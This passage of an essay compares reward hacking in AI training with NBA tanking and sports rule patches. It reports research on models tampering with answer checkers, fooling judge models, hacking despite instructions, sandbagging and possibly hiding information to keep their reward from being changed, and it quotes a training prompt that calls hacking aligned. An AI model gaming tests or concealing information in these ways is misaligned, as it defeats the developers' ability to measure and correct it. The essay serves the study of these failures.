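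Models have already exploited such biases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. The researchers in that earlier work proposed adding criteria to counter the trick, which amounts to patching the rubric. According to other work it cites, a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model changes, and gains measured by a model's own grading may not show up when a stronger judge does the grading.

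A developer can watch for the problem by grading answers with two judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this every 20 training steps, using the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the training judge accepts four while the stronger judge accepts two, the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, a gap of 0.4. A gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, since a judge that was always too generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap. The check fails if the model learns to exploit a bias that both judges share, because both scores would then rise together.

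### Prompts that permit gaming during training

The remedies so far are meant to keep the agent from profiting from an exploit. Inoculation prompting is meant to change what the model learns from the exploits that still occur. During training, the developer adds a prompt that explicitly allows the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before people use the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits the technique to two 2025 papers, one by Wichers and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues.

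A model may learn to cheat generally if training rewards it for cheating on an ordinary request. If the training prompt permits cheating, the model can learn to cheat only when permitted, so the habit should not carry over to ordinary requests, which don't give that permission.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on arithmetic puzzles where a model can tamper with the code that checks its answer. The models were given an extra instruction about this loophole, and both exploited it in nearly 100% of training attempts. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the tampering almost disappeared.

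The models had still learned the exploit, so a user whose request resembled the training prompt might trigger it. The training probably taught them little arithmetic, because they cheated in almost every attempt. Inoculation prompting can therefore limit the damage from a bad test, but the developer still has to repair the test for the model to learn the task. These results come from two small models and one kind of puzzle, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

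A developer can use the prompt to permit hacking without knowing which loopholes the model will find. One version of the prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* gives a few examples of exploits, such as a program that quits before the tests run, and asks the model to hack whenever it can because this will help developers find weak environments. It calls hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

Teaching the model in advance seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* found that training on synthetic documents, a common way to instil beliefs in a model, did not protect it from the wider misalignment that followed reward hacking. Developers therefore cannot assume that earlier training will determine what the model learns once cheating is rewarded.

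*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes a related approach, using labels that describe how an answer will be evaluated. While inoculation prompting tries to cut the link between a flawed reward and the model's later behaviour, these labels let the model learn how good behaviour differs between weaker and stronger evaluation, in the hope that it will extend the pattern to stricter oversight than it met in training. The paper's two experiments are deliberately small and cannot show whether the pattern would hold for a capable model facing a much stricter evaluator.

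## Where the comparison between leagues and AI agents holds

Developers who redesign a reward usually still have to patch it, because judge models, penalties and training prompts all leave some exploits open. There are two published arguments that such case-by-case fixes have limits. Both compare AI systems with people working under imperfect rules, so it is fair to test the arguments against sport.

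### The nearest strategy left unblocked

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when designers forbid an agent's preferred option, the agent switches to the closest option that the ban does not cover. The agent chose the forbidden option because it scored well, and a very similar one probably scores almost as well.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every known drug, it looks for new ones. After further patches it plans to pay humans to administer the drugs, and then to advertise them. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is capable enough to prevent the programmers from editing it again.

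The argument applies only if the agent searches for whatever scores well, it has too many options for anyone to check, and its designers cannot state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe has so few options that a ban on the centre square would work, because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent. Chess has far too many positions to check, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they never need to patch the definition of winning.

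Much of the sporting record fits these conditions. Football has few ways to count a goal, and dropping the 1994 rule that made some goals count double was enough to stop the own goals it encouraged. A basketball club that wants a worse record can trade its best players, rest them, claim they are injured or bench them in the fourth quarter, so a rule against any one of these leaves the others available.

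One tournament patched its rules against a computer program. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame in which players had to hold some ships back to carry fuel. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. From 1982 the organisers made such swaps slower. According to Lenat's account, quoted in a comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. Under one new rule, a damaged ship could help its fleet by sinking itself, because it then stopped reducing the fleet's agility.

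*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested repeated patching by training language models in simulated rule systems, including ones for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and adding constraints to close the loopholes the models exploited. In five settings, the number of loopholes found kept growing through all 100 rounds. In the patent and credit card settings, the models adapted to the wording of the patches and kept the underlying exploit. Many constraints had targeted the visible form of an exploit and missed how it worked, so better-written patches might have done more. Most settings reached their highest scores early, which suggests many later loopholes were worth little.

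*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Securing the test environment cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, with no significant change in how often models completed their tasks. Better protection of the evaluation alone reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%. The full set of measures had a larger effect, as one would expect if models blocked from one route often take another. But the benchmark tests finished models, which had no chance to train against the new defences.

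A patch can work without closing every loophole. Suppose a coding agent has time for only one approach. An honest repair passes the tests 60% of the time. Copying the fix from the project's history passes 95% of the time, installing a newer release 80%, and searching old build files 50%. If the developer blocks access to the history, the agent's best option is to install the newer release. If the developer blocks that too, the best option is an honest repair, even though the agent can still search the build files.

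On a harder task, where honest repair passes only 40% of the time, the build files become worth searching again. This may help explain why hacking in the benchmark was rare in tasks with one or two linked steps and rose sharply at five.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that a system which maximises a stated goal minus a list of penalties "looks totally doomed", and doubted that anyone would build one. Coding agents are now trained in a fairly similar way, with a reward for passing tests and penalties for known hacks. Stuart Armstrong proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an agent could learn the general rule behind its patches. An agent banned from breaking white vases and blue vases would infer that it should not break any vases. But it might instead infer a different rule that fits the same examples, such as to manipulate whoever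 writes the patches.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

People often work under badly specified agreements without exploiting every gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, ask what makes this possible. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. A complete contract would set the payment for every action in every situation, and economists have long accepted that people usually can't write one.

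Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. League rules fit the pattern too:

| Why a contract has gaps | The same problem in an AI reward | The same problem in a league |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every case | Harmful side effects that the designer did not foresee | Utah benching its stars only in the fourth quarter |
| A court cannot verify some facts | No known technique can teach the agent the right goal | The NBA cannot observe how weak a team really is |
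| The parties plan to renegotiate | The developer plans to revise the reward | The 3-2-1 lottery expires after the 2029 draft |
| A third party will settle disputes | Someone else will supply the missing terms | The league office decides what counts as "detrimental" |

Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract has no term about vases, but the worker walks around it because of law, custom and conscience. The worker knows that the employer may charge for the damage or dismiss them, and would probably feel ashamed of breaking the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

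Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need norms from outside the reward. The system would have to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield prefer this to a fixed set of norms written in by designers, because the right action depends on the situation. A robot carrying boxes should normally avoid breaking a vase in its path, but nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

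Sport supports the argument but also shows that outside norms can weaken. The NBA could punish Utah without a specific rule because people broadly agree that a club should try to win a close game. But Silver's account of how analytics changed the clubs' behaviour suggests that such a norm weakens once participants can calculate what they lose by following it.

Recognising a norm and giving it weight are separate problems for AI systems. AI graders already identify many hacks, as they did in Xiaomi's training. But in METR's 2025 tests, a model's hacking rate was still 80% when it was asked not to cheat. The model may not have recognised its own conduct as cheating, or it may have recognised the norm and given it too little weight.

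Another economic remedy for incomplete contracts is to sell the business to the agent, who then cares about all of its profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI equivalent. A company whose AI system tags photographs could also reward it for wider results, such as avoiding bad publicity, though these would still be proxies. Each NBA club already owns a small share of the league, so if one club's tanking cost the league $30 million in equally shared income, that club would lose only $1 million.

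### What leagues and developers have in common

Both leagues and developers rely on proxies that become less accurate as participants learn to exploit them. CBS Sports' *NBA Draft Lottery reform winners and losers* estimates that as many as nine teams arguably tanked in 2025–26, a number that had risen steadily since the NBA approved flatter odds in 2017. New Orleans, which had no reason to lose because it had traded away its pick, went from the worst record on 10 December to a tie for seventh-worst. If so many other teams were losing on purpose, the final standings were a poor measure of which teams needed help.

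Coding tests similarly accept some wrong solutions, though the number can be small. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked passing solutions on public leaderboards and found that 12 of 1,344 were wrong on the DeepSWE benchmark and 4 of 142 on Terminal-Bench 2.

When a league or developer patches one exploit, another can also take its place. In 2014 Zach Lowe warned in Grantland's *10 Takeaways From the NBA's Rejection of Lottery Reform* that most proposals would "mostly move the tanking leverage point around". Equal odds, for example, might tempt a team to drop quietly out of the playoff race. The 3-2-1 lottery has created much the same temptation. According to theScore's *7 takeaways and questions about NBA lottery reform*, the new lottery's ban on protecting picks from 12th to 15th removed the main reason that middling teams had tanked, but a team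 now gains by slipping from 10th to 11th in its conference. The patch is still progress if the new exploit tempts fewer teams, or tempts them less, so a league or developer should compare what the old and new exploits are worth before calling a patch a failure.

Any guarantee also depends on assumptions about the participant. COLA works only if clubs prefer the playoffs to the lottery, and the theorems about drafts and rewards depend on what a team wants or which policies an agent can follow. Wang and Huang note that their model fails if the agent does not respond to evaluation at all.

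A model that scores low on purpose because a high score would be costly is the direct counterpart of a tanking team.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A club wants good players whatever the draft rules are, and a fine does not change that, whereas a model's aims come largely from training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI agent and its designer should in principle share a goal, because the designer sets it, but that their interests diverge once the agent starts learning from a flawed reward. A developer therefore has more influence over an agent's aims than a league has over a club's, and can also do more damage. In *Countdown-Code*, removing one instruction after training almost ended a learned exploit, but a league cannot expect a club that has tanked for a season to stop wanting high picks.

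A developer can also examine an agent in ways that a league cannot examine a club. Wang and Huang suggest estimating how strongly the score drives an agent by comparing how it behaves with and without evaluation. This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is being evaluated, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat how often models mentioned being tested as a lower limit on how often they suspect it.

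Developers can look for exploits before training starts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, one AI system writes a wrong solution that passes a task's tests, and another writes a new test to block it. The researchers then check whether the new test accepts the correct solution and rejects the wrong one. A single round of attacks found exploits in 23 of the 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1.

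The NBA cannot replay a season under a different lottery, and it has changed the lottery rules only about half a dozen times in 40 years. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, describes 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks during a single run. Some fixes closed exploits and others repaired broken tasks. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand, so an audit can miss many problems.

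In one leak, a branch of the project's history in Xiaomi's MiMo coding environment contained reference solutions. If these were the tasks described in *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's hack agent missed an important exploit, but the tasks may have come from an earlier version.

Fast repair partly offsets the larger number of things an AI agent can try. Each step of Xiaomi's training had about 25,000 attempts, while an NBA season has 1,230 games. If every task had an exploit that a model stumbled on once in 10,000 attempts, the model would find it two or three times in a single step, and training would reinforce it. Clubs try far fewer things, but they read the rules and plan. About two weeks before the season began, Ziller identified the incentive to drop out of the play-in race. A league can therefore expect people to find many of its loopholes by reading the rules, while a developer also has to look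 for exploits that nobody would think to try.

Changes to league rules also need the votes of the clubs they bind. In 2014 a plan to flatten the lottery odds won 17 of 30 votes but needed 23 (Bangor Daily News, 2014). Two days earlier, according to Grantland, league officials had expected at most two votes against. But over the weekend before the vote, Oklahoma City's general manager had begun quietly lobbying other clubs. He argued that the change would hurt small-market teams, which rely on high picks because they struggle to attract stars. Some clubs also seem to have voted according to the picks they had traded. Memphis voted in favour, and the new odds would have given it a better chance of keeping a protected pick.

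A developer can change a model's reward without the model's consent. Clubs that vote on a rule have a reason to look for problems before it takes effect, but the developer gets no comparable warning from a model about a bad reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a more advanced system might hide information to stop its designers from changing its reward, which would leave the developer in something closer to a negotiation.

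### Choosing between a patch and a redesign

These similarities and differences suggest three questions for a designer who has found an exploit:

- Does the exploit depend on one feature that the designer can remove?
- Would the designer notice a failed fix in time to correct it?
- Does the objective itself reward the unwanted act?

The last question matters most. If the objective rewards the act, a patch only makes one way of doing it harder, so the designer should look for a redesign. Otherwise a patch is usually better, provided the designer can remove the feature and would soon notice a failure. Nobody has tested this rule of thumb as a procedure.

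Two earlier cases illustrate the comparison. One is a team losing to improve its draft odds under the NBA's 2019 to 2026 rules, and the other is an AI agent copying a fix that developers left in a coding task.

| Question | Losing for a better pick | Copying a leftover fix |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on one removable feature? | No. Clubs can trade, rest or bench players | Mostly. The agent needs access to the answer |
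| Would the designer notice a failed fix in time? | Probably not. Each season gives only one draft | Usually. Reviewers can check attempts during training |
| Does the objective reward the act? | Yes. At most places in the lottery, a worse record brought better odds | No. The tests reward working code, and an honest repair scores just as well |
| Better choice | Redesign | Patch |

The NBA tried patches first. Its policy on resting players and its fines penalized some kinds of tanking, but a worse record still brought better draft odds. The 3-2-1 lottery removed that reward for the teams at the bottom. It also gives the weakest teams less help, so a league that decides to redesign its rules still has to choose which redesign to adopt.

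In the coding case, replacing the reward would gain little, because honest work already earns full marks on the tests. The phrase "one removable feature" slightly understates the problem, because *Maco-RL*'s developers had to remove several separate sources of answers, including installed copies of the software. The answer to the second question could also change if reviewers found the copying only after the model had learned to look for shortcuts everywhere. The developer would then have to retrain the model as well as clean up the tasks.

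A designer has to ask the questions again when the surrounding rules change. FIFA found this when it compared third-placed teams across groups, which weakened the protection that simultaneous last matches had given. For AI agents, the usual change is a new tool. Wang and Huang predict that even as developers train models to avoid known problems, each added tool will create new kinds of work that no test covers. A coding task that was safe for an agent without internet access needs another check once the agent can download files.
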